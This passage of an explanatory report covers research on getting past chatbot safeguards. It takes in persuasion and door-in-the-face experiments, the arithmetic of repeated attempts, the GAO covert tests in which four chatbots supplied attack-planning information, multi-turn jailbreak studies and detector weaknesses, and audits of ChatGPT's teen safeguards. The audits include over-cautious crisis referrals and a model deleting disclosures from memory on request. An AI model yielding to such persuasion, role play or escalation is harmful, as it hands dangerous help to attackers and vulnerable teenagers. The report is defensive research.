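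The larger follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested three reasoning models: GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers asked each model how to make six regulated substances. For each of the seven principles, they wrote a prompt that used it and a matched one that did not. They ran every combination of model, substance and prompt 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. Another model graded the replies as no, partial or full compliance, and its grades agreed fairly well with those of two human raters.

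Overall, compliance rose from 35.3% without persuasion to 51.3% with it. The table gives the rates for each principle, without and with persuasion.

| Principle | What the user adds | Insult, GPT-4o mini (2025) | Regulated substances, three models (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | An expert's backing | 32% → 72% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment | An easier, related request first | 19% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
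| Liking | Praise | 28% → 50% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity | A favour done for the model | 12% → 23% | 24% → 31% |
| Scarcity | A shortage of time | 13% → 85% | 54% → 63% |
| Social proof | The claim that others do the same | 90% → 96% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity | A shared identity, such as family | 2% → 47% | 23% → 45% |

Each principle raised compliance in each of the three models, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. Some effects were very large. In one experiment, an appeal to a family tie raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66%, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine. Meincke told the magazine he would be surprised if the problem ever disappeared completely.

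The researchers ran a pilot and chose substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied, because an effect of persuasion can't show up if the answer is always the same. The results, including the 35% baseline, therefore describe borderline requests, not requests for illegal drug recipes in general. Larger models from the same three companies might have responded differently.

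The smaller effect in 2026 is also only weak evidence of progress, because the follow-up both used newer models that reason before they answer and dropped the easy request for an insult. The researchers think both changes contributed.

### Asking for too much first

In 1975, Cialdini and colleagues showed that people are more likely to agree to a request if they have just refused a larger one. In their original experiment, 50% agreed after refusing the larger request, compared with 17% of those who heard only the smaller one. Psychologists call asking for more first the door-in-the-face technique. The Wharton experiments did not test it, but Jordan did in August 2026, on nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and published the results in September.

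The main experiment used 60 small requests for a hedged opinion, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about its known problems. The matching large request told the model to rank every agency, call the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed. Each small request appeared in four conditions, ten times per model:

- The user made the small request directly.
- The user first made the matching large request.
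- The user first asked a harmless factual question on the same topic.
- The user first made a large request on an unrelated topic.

The harmless question tested whether any earlier exchange would have the same effect, and the unrelated request tested whether any earlier refusal would. Two models from other companies judged each reply without seeing the earlier messages, and a reply counted as an answer only if both judges agreed. The table gives the share of small requests that each model answered when asked directly, and by how many percentage points that share changed in the other conditions.

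| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After an unrelated large request | After the matching large request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | −18.5 | +16.8 | +36.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | −6.2 | +10.7 | +25.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | −15.6 | −6.5 | +16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | −3.7 | +0.3 | +13.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | −34.5 | −12.8 | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | −10.5 | −11.8 | −2.2 |
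| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | −17.8 | −23.8 | −15.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | −29.5 | −30.5 | −16.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | −24.0 | −25.8 | −23.0 |

Changes of less than 7 points could be due to chance. Jordan compared the unrelated requests with a separate set of direct requests with almost the same baselines.

The technique worked on four Anthropic models and backfired on three others, one of them also from Anthropic. Every model answered at least slightly more often after the matching large request than after the unrelated one, so moving to a smaller version of the same request helped somewhat in itself. On four of the nine models, however, the earlier refusal lowered the chance of an answer by more than this gain, although for Gemini 3 Flash the overall drop was small enough to be chance. Opus 5 answered part of many large requests instead of refusing them outright, but its gain was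 still 34 points when Jordan counted only the conversations with a refusal.

None of these small requests was dangerous. Jordan also tried the technique on requests from public safety tests that six of the models had sometimes refused. It did not significantly increase how often any of the six answered. Opus 5 answered 13 points less often, but with only 30 requests that drop may be chance. Most of the refused requests in these tests asked for something usable, so these results provide no evidence that asking for too much first helps users obtain dangerous instructions.

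### Social pressure or patterns in text?

Meincke and colleagues call the behaviour they found "parahuman", because the models respond to social cues much as people do. The researchers think the most plausible explanation is that models have learned from human writing in which experts get deference and relatives get favours, and that they continue a conversation in line with those patterns. Human raters probably reinforced the patterns, they add, by rewarding polite, cooperative replies. This explanation is simpler than supposing that a chatbot feels flattered or obliged, and the researchers do not claim that the models have feelings.

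The researchers' own figures from the 2026 experiment support the simpler account. With no persuasion added, compliance ranged from 19% to 57% depending on which principle's control prompt they used, even though the models and substances were the same. Differences in how they set up an ordinary request therefore changed compliance by up to 38 points, more than twice the average effect of persuasion. Some control prompts may have contained mild persuasion, but if a model were mainly responding to social pressure, its compliance should not vary so much without that pressure.

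The strong effect of commitment does not require the model to want to keep its word either, because once a conversation contains an answer to a similar request, answering again is the consistent way to continue. Jordan also uses consistency to explain the door-in-the-face results. A model that has refused to present guesswork as fact can offer an opinion without contradicting itself, but one that has refused to write a harmful program would contradict itself by writing a shorter version.

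The same techniques don't work on every model, which suggests that models don't simply share human weaknesses. On GPT-5 mini, the commitment technique raised the share of requests that the model did not refuse from 33% to 66%. The door-in-the-face technique had no clear effect on that model, although the two experiments used different requests. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered similar shares of Jordan's small requests when asked directly, but the technique raised one model's share and lowered the other's.

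These differences are also hard to explain by human text alone, because companies train their models on broadly similar writing. Much of the variation probably comes from the later stages of training, which each company does differently. A persuasion technique that works on one model may therefore fail or backfire on another, and developers need to repeat such tests whenever they release a new version.

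## How much do repeated attempts and long conversations raise the odds?

A user who doesn't know which wording will work on a particular model can keep trying. Repetition helps because a model's replies vary from one attempt to the next. A long conversation can also help, because the model's earlier answers influence its later ones. The two effects often occur together, and many published tests don't separate them.

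### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose that every attempt at a bypass has the same probability p of success, and that no attempt affects the next. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts, the chance of at least one bypass is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 99% after 500. Few people would type the same request 500 times, but a simple program can send it that many times.

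These figures assume every request is equally likely to succeed, but published success rates are usually averages over many different requests. Suppose a model never answers half of the requests on a list and answers the other half 2% of the time. On average, 1% of attempts still succeed, but after 100 attempts at each request, only 43% of the requests have succeeded at least once, and with more attempts that share levels off at 50%. In a more extreme case, the model always answers one request in a hundred and never answers the others, so the share stays at 1% however many attempts are made. The table gives the share of requests that succeed at least once in each case.

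| Attempts at each request | All requests succeed 1% of the time | Half never succeed, half succeed 2% of the time | One in 100 always succeeds, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 1% |
| 500 | 99% | 50% | 1% |

If each request's odds stay the same from one attempt to the next, the simple formula gives the highest figure possible for an average of 1%. Any variation in odds between requests lowers that figure. To find out which column is closest to a real model, testers have to repeat each request many times and measure both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of goals reached at least once.

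In practice the odds change between attempts. This is partly because users learn from refusals, and partly because resending a refused prompt works far better in a new conversation than in the same one, as seen in the WildChat log. At the 28% success rate recorded for new conversations, three tries would give a 63% chance of at least one answer, although variation between prompts would again make the true figure lower. For borderline requests like these, a few tries can be enough. The hundreds of attempts in the table are more relevant to automated attacks and unusually determined people.

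### A covert test of four chatbots

In the spring of 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress, tested what determined people could get from consumer chatbots without telling the companies about the tests. GAO released the report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (GAO-27-108814), on 18 November 2026. An earlier GAO overview of AI misuse mentioned researchers who claimed to have got past a new system's safeguards one day after its release.

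GAO used survey and web traffic data to choose four widely used American chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) explains that the investigators randomly assigned two of them to a scenario about a mass-casualty attack and two to a scenario about attacking the electrical grid to cause economic harm. They tested the consumer versions available at the time, which Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. GAO withheld its prompts and does not identify which chatbot produced which results. The investigators' techniques included role play, disguised purposes and gradual escalation, so they did much more than repeat the same requests.

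All four chatbots refused some requests at first, but each later supplied information that GAO considered usable for planning an attack, in less than 12 hours of testing. GAO notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The investigators combined the replies with outside sources and their own experience to assemble plans, then checked the plans by doing research, visiting sites and consulting experts. They judged the plans largely viable, though some of the chatbots' information, including maps, was wrong.

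The companies' later safeguards did little to interrupt the tests. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors could not determine whether they did so for safety or by mistake. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* adds that the chatbots had already given the investigators the removed information.

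GAO assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack, a lower bar than whether an attack would succeed. The investigators modified some of their checks for safety reasons, and they did not test every instruction. GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured one point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance and did not support comparisons between the chatbots. The tests therefore show that capable, persistent people could get past the safeguards of all four products that spring, but they don't provide a value for p or estimate how often an ordinary user would succeed.

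Anthropic also objected that GAO had no baseline for what the same investigators could have found without a chatbot. Without that baseline, nobody can say how much the chatbots added to the danger. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring any speed advantage was outside its scope. In its letter, quoted in WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can obtain harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. It said it could not verify the findings and asked GAO for enough detail to reproduce them.

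Google replied that the tests involved earlier models and that it continues to improve its safeguards. SpaceXAI, which operates Grok, said it had since improved every layer of its technology. It also said it moderates accounts according to risk, and that the paid American accounts GAO used are lower risk than free or foreign ones, as FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports. If so, the Grok results may not apply to free accounts.

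OpenAI gave the most detailed reply, saying that ChatGPT had refused many requests or offered safer responses, and that GAO had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators and outside sources. GAO answered that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that could be used in an attack. An OpenAI spokesperson also told ABC News that the tests used an older version of ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026).

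OpenAI then ran the requests behind 325 of the reviewed responses through GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said the newer model generally refused more and offered safer alternatives. It judged that three of the original responses had fallen short of its policies, and Astra refused the prompts that had led to them. GAO's report does not independently verify any of this. The replay was also a narrower test than the original because it only reused old prompts, whereas an investigator facing Astra would have read its refusals and written new prompts in response.

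If those three responses all came from the 325, they make up about 0.9% of them, close to the 1% in the formula. A chatbot can give acceptable replies about 99% of the time and still fail when a tester persists. But OpenAI's count may understate the problem, because OpenAI judged responses one at a time, while GAO judged their combined effect. Someone can assemble a plan from many answers that individually break no rule.

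### How a conversation differs from a series of retries

When a user starts again in a new conversation, the model usually knows nothing about the earlier attempt. Within a conversation it processes the previous messages and its own replies along with each new request, so the odds can change at every step. If pᵢ is the chance of success at message i, given everything before it, the formula becomes

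P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first message has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards and that this chance doubles with each message, reaching 16% at the fifth. The chance of at least one success is then 28%, compared with 5% for five independent attempts that each have a 1% chance.

Earlier messages can raise or lower the odds of getting past a safeguard. A refusal seems to make another refusal more likely, which would explain why resending a prompt worked so much less often in the same WildChat conversation than in a new one. An earlier answer can make a refusal less likely, as it did with the commitment technique in the persuasion experiments. But opening with a harmless question backfired in Jordan's tests.

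A conversation also lets a user obtain an answer in pieces. Suppose the detective novel has six suspects, and a reader asks the bookshop's chatbot, one at a time, what happens to five of them after the story ends. One marries, one emigrates and three go back to work, so the reader can guess that the sixth went to prison. None of the five replies names the murderer, so a safeguard that checks each reply separately finds nothing to block. It would have to keep track of what the reader has already learned. If the reader asked each question in a new conversation, even a safeguard that reads whole conversations would miss the pattern, and only account monitoring could connect the questions.

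Safeguards can weaken in long conversations even when nobody is trying to get past them. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. Its example was a chatbot that correctly suggests a suicide helpline when someone first mentions their intent but, after many messages over a long time, gives an answer that violates the safeguards. This is a serious concern for teenagers who talk to a chatbot for months.

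OpenAI did not publish a rate or say how long a conversation must be before the weakening begins. One plausible cause is that few of the model's training examples resemble a conversation with hundreds of messages. OpenAI's statement predates GPT-6 Astra by a year, so it is evidence of how ChatGPT behaved in 2025, and the problem may now be smaller.

### What tests of longer conversations have measured

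Tests with a single prompt cannot detect any of these effects. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (August 2024), Li, Han and colleagues tested how much difference this makes. They worked with Scale, a company that carries out red-teaming for clients, and used experienced human testers who could respond to what the model said. The testers tried 240 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a standard test collection, against some of the best defences researchers had developed by then.

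The testers succeeded on more than 70% of the harmful behaviours. Automated attacks that used one prompt had reported success rates below 10% against the same defences. People also recovered hazardous biological knowledge from models that had gone through "unlearning", training meant to remove such knowledge. The researchers published 537 of the successful conversations, containing 2,912 prompts, or about five per conversation.

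This comparison replaced both a program with a person and a single prompt with a conversation, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. Skilled people might also have found better single prompts. The collection suggests that elaborate tricks were often unnecessary, because the largest categories after disguised wording (156 conversations) were direct requests (146) and hidden intentions (109). The 70% figure is out of date as a measure of today's chatbots, but researchers still use the conversations to test detectors.

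A more recent Cisco study covered 15 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports totals of 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 prompts spread over 1,456 conversations, an average of 4.8 per conversation. The attacks in conversations used role play, ambiguity, reframing after refusals, splitting up requests and gradual escalation. Depending on the model, these attacks succeeded 8% to 88% of the time, compared with 2% to 65% for single prompts.

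Cisco sells AI security products, and its researchers concluded that security has to move outside the model, to measures such as monitoring and "runtime guardrails". That conclusion suits its business, which doesn't make the measurements wrong. But they also need careful interpretation because every conversation offers several chances to succeed, so the success rate would be somewhat higher than for a single prompt even if context had no effect. The last column of the table shows the results of the simple formula for Cisco's single-prompt rates, with k = 5.

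| Model | Single prompts that succeeded | Attacks in conversations that succeeded | Five independent attempts at the single-prompt rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% | 88% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | over 99% |

For Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast, five independent attempts would account for the whole increase. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro failed more often than five independent attempts would predict, which suggests that the conversations helped the attacker beyond giving extra chances. But the study averaged only about 97 conversations per model, so each conversation rate could be off by up to 9 points through chance alone, and Gemini's excess is barely larger than that.

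Attacks on Nova Micro succeeded less often in conversations than with single prompts. That would be very unlikely if the conversations had started with the same prompts and then continued, so the two tests must have used different requests or techniques. This difference may also explain some of the gap for the other models. Amazon's three models were the only ones that resisted attacks in conversations better than single prompts. One of them, Nova 2 Lite, had the lowest attack success rate in conversations of all 15 models, at about 8%.

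Zheng and colleagues' simulated conversations offer some independent support for the GPT-5.4 figure, because the share containing a harmful reply rose by a similar amount. The simulated users had harmless purposes, so the risk of a harmful reply can grow over a conversation even when nobody is attacking the model.

A model's settings can matter as much as the choice of model. When Cisco switched on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate of attacks in conversations fell from 88.3% to 43.5%. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the researchers found no mention of such differences between settings in the public benchmarks and model documentation they reviewed. They recommend that companies publish results for conversations with every release, broken down by type of attack. They also recommend that staff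 review a model before deployment if its two rates differ by more than 15 points, as they did for eight of the 15 models.

### Detecting an attack spread over several messages

If the harmful intent appears only over the course of a conversation, a company could try to detect it there. Sheta and Masoudi, in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), studied a detector that other researchers had designed for single prompts. It calculates how the model's internal numbers would have to change to make an agreeable opening to the reply more likely. For harmful prompts, these changes tend to go in a similar direction. If g(x) is the direction for a prompt x, and g_unsafe is the average direction for a set of known harmful prompts, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

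score(x) = cos(g(x), g_unsafe)

A score of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. To apply the detector to a conversation, the researchers scored each of the user's messages separately, or in groups of up to seven consecutive messages, and kept the highest score. In another version, they scored all the user's messages together. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, with Scale's 537 conversations as the attacks.

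The researchers measured the detector by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. With groups of three messages, the detector reached 0.98 when the harmless conversations were 183 tidy exchanges that another AI model had written about subjects such as cooking and travel. When they replaced these with 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, matched to the attacks in length, the AUC fell to 0.76.

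The false positives increased even more. A threshold that flagged 9% of the artificial conversations flagged 91% of the real ones. Real users write ambiguous requests, role play and emotional messages that can look like attacks. The researchers deliberately left actual jailbreaks in the WildChat sample, so some flags were correct. But jailbreaks are too rare in that log to explain more than a small part of the 91%.

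Longer conversations also cause more false alarms in a detector that keeps the highest score, because each additional message could trigger one. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, it will flag 18% of harmless conversations with 20 messages. Many of the artificial conversations had only two user messages, which probably made the detector look better than it was. Sheta and Masoudi recommend setting thresholds on a service's own real conversations and adjusting them for length.

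This detector performed worse when it read more of the conversation. Its AUC was 0.81 when it scored single messages and 0.74 when it scored all the user's messages together, apparently because harmless messages diluted the signal from the harmful ones. With the threshold set to flag 10% of the real harmless conversations, it caught 51% of the attacks when scoring single messages and 32% when scoring them all together. Even the single-message version would be hard to use, because if 100 out of 10,000 conversations were attacks, it would correctly flag 51 and wrongly flag 990.

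The detector failed completely on another group of attacks, in which an automated system moved gradually from innocent questions to a harmful goal. Across 149 successful conversations, the AUC was 0.50 for single messages, which is no better than chance, and 0.31 for groups of three, which means the detector tended to rate ordinary conversations as more suspicious than the attacks. The attacker's messages were neutral and formal, and the harmful material was in the chatbot's replies, which the detector did not read.

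These results apply mainly to one type of detector. On Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, that detector did little better than guessing, and scoring the whole history worked best, the reverse of the pattern on Llama. Meta's classifier Llama Guard 3 also did badly, but the researchers gave it only the user's messages, and it was designed to check replies too. A classifier that reads both sides of the conversation could recognise harmful material in a reply even if the questions looked innocent, but it would still have trouble when the user collects the answer in pieces that are each harmless.

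### Making persistence more expensive

A developer who cannot reduce p to zero can still make a bypass take longer by lowering it. Under the simple formula, an attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance of success when p is 1%, and 693 when p is 0.1%. The extra attempts may discourage a curious user, and they give the company more opportunities to notice and stop a persistent one.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. But between two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose roughly 40-fold, from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours.

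Seven hours is still less than a working day, and the comparison covers only two models and one kind of misuse, on which companies have concentrated their strongest safeguards. Less skilled people would presumably need longer, if they succeeded at all. The figure also covers only the time needed to find a universal jailbreak. Once someone has found one, others can copy it in seconds, as they did on forums in 2023, so the extra hours protect a chatbot for long only if the company finds and fixes the weakness quickly. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes how the company and government testers red-teamed its safeguards against biological misuse together and worked rapidly to fix the weaknesses they found.

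New models do not always resist jailbreaks better than earlier ones. In its report on the GPT-6.2 models, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI describes "regressions in jailbreak resistance". The company responded by adjusting when both models refuse high-risk requests.

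## What happens when the user is a child or a teenager?

Most of the evidence about minors and chatbot safeguards comes from adults posing as teenagers. They open accounts with a teenager's age, or describe themselves as young, and send prepared prompts. These tests show how a chatbot responds to a supposed 14-year-old who asks about self-harm, but not how many real 14-year-olds ask or what they do after a refusal. Court files contain real teenagers' messages, but each file covers one person and usually exists because that person came to harm.

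Surveys show that many minors talk to chatbots. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, an October 2026 assessment by an American child-safety organisation, quotes a survey in which 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used an AI chatbot and 40% named ChatGPT. An earlier study by the same organisation found that more than 70% of American teenagers turned to chatbots for companionship and half used AI companions regularly, according to an Associated Press story carried by Global News. OpenAI reported that fewer than 2% of teenage users spent more than three hours in a row on ChatGPT, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

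These figures measure how much minors use chatbots, not how often they get past safeguards. The UK survey about getting round refusals covered only adults. The WildChat log is also little help in identifying minors, because its users didn't need an account.

### Tests with invented teenagers in 2025

In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that campaigns against online harms, published a test in which researchers posed as vulnerable teenagers and rated more than half of 1,200 ChatGPT replies harmful. Global News reports that when the chatbot refused, the researchers easily got the same information by claiming it was "for a presentation" or for a friend. ChatGPT also frequently shared helpful information such as a crisis hotline, according to WZID, a radio station that carried the same story.

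OpenAI said it trains ChatGPT to encourage people who mention self-harm to contact professionals or people they trust. In a statement quoted in FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*, it added that some conversations start harmless and turn to more sensitive topics, and that its work was ongoing.

Giving a new purpose for a request is one of the simplest ways to reword it, and a teenager could think of it without special knowledge. But "more than half" is a share of replies to prompts the researchers selected, so it doesn't mean that ChatGPT gave harmful advice to half of its teenage users or that half of its refusals failed. The result is also old, because the researchers almost certainly tested a model from before GPT-5, with the older refusal training.

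Three months later, Common Sense Media and Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab assessed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI as sources of emotional support for teenagers. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) rated the risk "unacceptable", the worst grade on its scale. The chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but they often failed to recognise other mental health conditions, which affect 20% of young people, according to the organisation's press release.

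Performance also "degraded dramatically" in longer conversations that resembled real teenage use, according to the assessors quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Report Finds That Leading Chatbots Are a Disaster for Teens*. OpenAI had admitted a similar weakness in ChatGPT that August, and the assessment suggests that other companies' chatbots shared it. In most of these failures, the invented teenagers gave signs of illness and the chatbot missed them. These were not bypasses, because the teenagers weren't seeking an answer that the chatbot should have withheld. A safeguard for minors therefore has to notice signs of illness as well as refuse harmful requests.

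### How ChatGPT for Teens works

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. Common Sense Media describes it as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that OpenAI turns on for certain accounts. Despite its name, it is not a separate app or model.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that users automatically get the teen version of ChatGPT if they give an age between 13 and 17, or if OpenAI's system estimates that they are under 18. The system, in use since January 2026, uses the age the user has stated and signals such as the hours of use. Users whose age is uncertain also get the teen version. A setting that reduces sensitive content is on by default, and teenagers cannot switch it off.

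OpenAI also has stricter role-play rules for these accounts in the under-18 section of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The model should not take part in first-person sexual or violent role play, even if the scene is not graphic. It should also avoid using romantic language, encouraging teenagers to depend on it emotionally, or suggesting that it is conscious or can feel. An adult can ask ChatGPT to speak as a character in a violent scene, but it should refuse the same request from a 15-year-old. The rule concerns scenes in which the chatbot plays a part, so a teenager can presumably still get help with a short story that contains a fight.

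Parents can receive alerts only if they have linked their account to their teenager's. OpenAI's systems flag conversations that suggest suicide, self-harm or violence and, since 10 September, eating disorders. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, told Engadget that full-time employees review everything the systems flag before a parent is alerted, and that the company aims to alert parents within an hour of the prompt. Ticong (2026) notes in *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens* that linking does not let parents read the chats. The teenager decides whether to link the accounts and can unlink them at any time.

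Unlike a refusal, an alert can bring in an adult who is near the child. But this works only if the account lists the right age, a parent has linked to it, the system flags the conversation, and a reviewer confirms the flag in time.

### A test before and after the launch

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts from 13 July to 17 August 2026, just before the launch. It repeated the tests on the new version between 25 August and 28 September. The two rounds used more than 4,000 prompts in total, split about evenly.

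The largest set concerned mental health. The institute wrote 390 prompts and had three child and adolescent psychiatrists decide in advance which ones called for a crisis response. They chose 201. Testers sent these prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent, and recorded what each reply contained. The table gives the results for the 201 prompts.

| What the reply contained | Before the launch | After the launch |
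|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as advice to act immediately | 88% | 78% |

After the launch, about one reply in four still offered no hotline, professional or medical resource. The share that did offer one fell from 77% to 74%, a difference of about six prompts that could easily be chance. Most of the other changes are slightly larger than chance would usually produce, but the teen settings may not have caused them. The institute acknowledges that OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. It also did not calculate how often its raters agreed.

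The changes behind these averages varied widely by topic. For depression, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3%, and for psychosis from 64% to 32%. For suicide and self-harm it fell from 88% to 77%, although the share that offered any resource stayed at 88%. For substance use it rose from 4% to 58%. No reply about eating disorders named a hotline in either round, but the share that offered any resource rose slightly after the launch.

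ChatGPT offered a crisis resource, such as a hotline, in reply to 27 of the 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), although the experts judged that none of them called for one. The institute worries that a teenager who keeps seeing unnecessary referrals will stop reading them. The chatbot was too cautious on this subject and not cautious enough on others, and making it more cautious everywhere would fix only the second problem.

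The replies also became about half as long, but harder to read. On the same prompts, their average reading level rose from about eighth grade (age 13 or 14) to nearly tenth. Before the launch, almost every reply to a crisis prompt contained a question, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger. Afterwards, only 13% did. Such questions matter because the right response can depend on facts the first message leaves out.

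### What held up and what did not

The refusals held up best. ChatGPT refused every prompt for romantic or sexual role play, before and after the launch. It generally did not give methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food, and it refused to help hide an eating disorder from a parent. Testers posing as a 13-year-old kept asking a refused question about self-harm under a series of harmless pretexts, much as the researchers had in August 2025. The institute concluded that ChatGPT did not directly facilitate self-harm in its testing. This suggests that giving a false purpose now works less well on the most dangerous subjects, although the two groups of testers used different prompts.

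The rule against violent role play was weaker. ChatGPT sometimes said it would not play a scene, or would keep it non-graphic, and then narrated the scene in the first person anyway. KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* reports that the block on role play worked, but this is true only of romantic and sexual role play. Even there, the chatbot caught open declarations of love but missed less direct approaches, answering as a partner when testers asked questions that assumed a relationship. This is consistent with refusal training covering some wordings better than others.

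The rules against acting like a friend had little visible effect. The institute sent 168 prompts about topics such as friendship, feelings and interests from accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. Most replies were practically the same as before the launch, and the chatbot still described its own preferences and fears. When the user said that friends thought they talked to it too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." A teenager who treats a chatbot as a friend has more reason to keep talking, and safeguards have been least reliable in long conversations.

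Several limits were easy to undo. Parents can set "Study Hours", when new chats start in a tutoring mode that gives hints instead of answers. A teenager can leave this mode with one small edit. In 80 test runs with the mode off, ChatGPT gave reminders about homework in 91% but completed the assignment in all of them. "Quiet Hours", when a parent shuts the app down, were harder to avoid, but changing a device setting was enough. Unfinished homework is a minor harm, but these features are a fair measure of how long a limit lasts when the person it restricts can remove it.

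A more serious failure came after a tester who had described symptoms of psychosis claimed to have been joking and asked ChatGPT to forget everything and tell nobody. ChatGPT recommended talking to an adult, but it also removed the disclosures from its memory. A frightened teenager could easily send such a message, and erasing the record could make it harder for ChatGPT to take the symptoms into account in later conversations.

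Break reminders also seem to depend on the length of a single chat, not the total time a teenager spends in the app. In nearly 2,000 prompts after the launch, testers saw two reminders, each in a conversation of more than 150 messages. None appeared in three-hour sessions of almost 400 prompts spread over several chats. The same limitation lets users get past a refusal by starting a new conversation.

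Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. It gives this rating, its worst, to any chatbot that responds adequately to fewer than 95% of crisis prompts on any one of five severe harms. ChatGPT missed the threshold on three: suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and disordered eating. It failed mostly by not connecting the teenager with help, rather than by giving dangerous instructions.

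### The dispute over alerts

In a separate test, the institute created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each one to a parent before starting any conversations. Testers then posed as four teenagers in crisis, of whom one was suicidal, one self-harmed and two had eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all contained explicit disclosures. None ever produced an alert, although OpenAI's target is to send one within an hour.

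OpenAI objected that the testers had not waited long enough. It told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and it has since added this to its help pages. It told Engadget that most of the testing may have finished before the controls were active, and that a technical issue may also have caused a delay. It also rejected the broader conclusion, saying the tests did not accurately reflect how its teen safeguards work in practice.

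Tom Siegel, who heads the institute, replied in a statement to the American broadcaster NPR that several accounts had been linked for longer than the activation period and still produced no alerts. If so, the activation period cannot explain every missing alert. But accounts linked for less than three hours are weak evidence of how the system works once it is running, so fewer than the full dozen or more are useful for judging it. The tests of two of the four invented teenagers also depended on eating-disorder alerts, which could not have been triggered by any of their conversations before 10 September.

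The institute's longer tests avoid the problem, because those accounts had been in use for weeks. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts from one linked account. The psychiatrists judged that 541 of them called for a crisis resource. The parent received two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after it. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from another account, 251 of them crisis prompts. The parent again received two alerts, this time within an hour of the testing on those topics.

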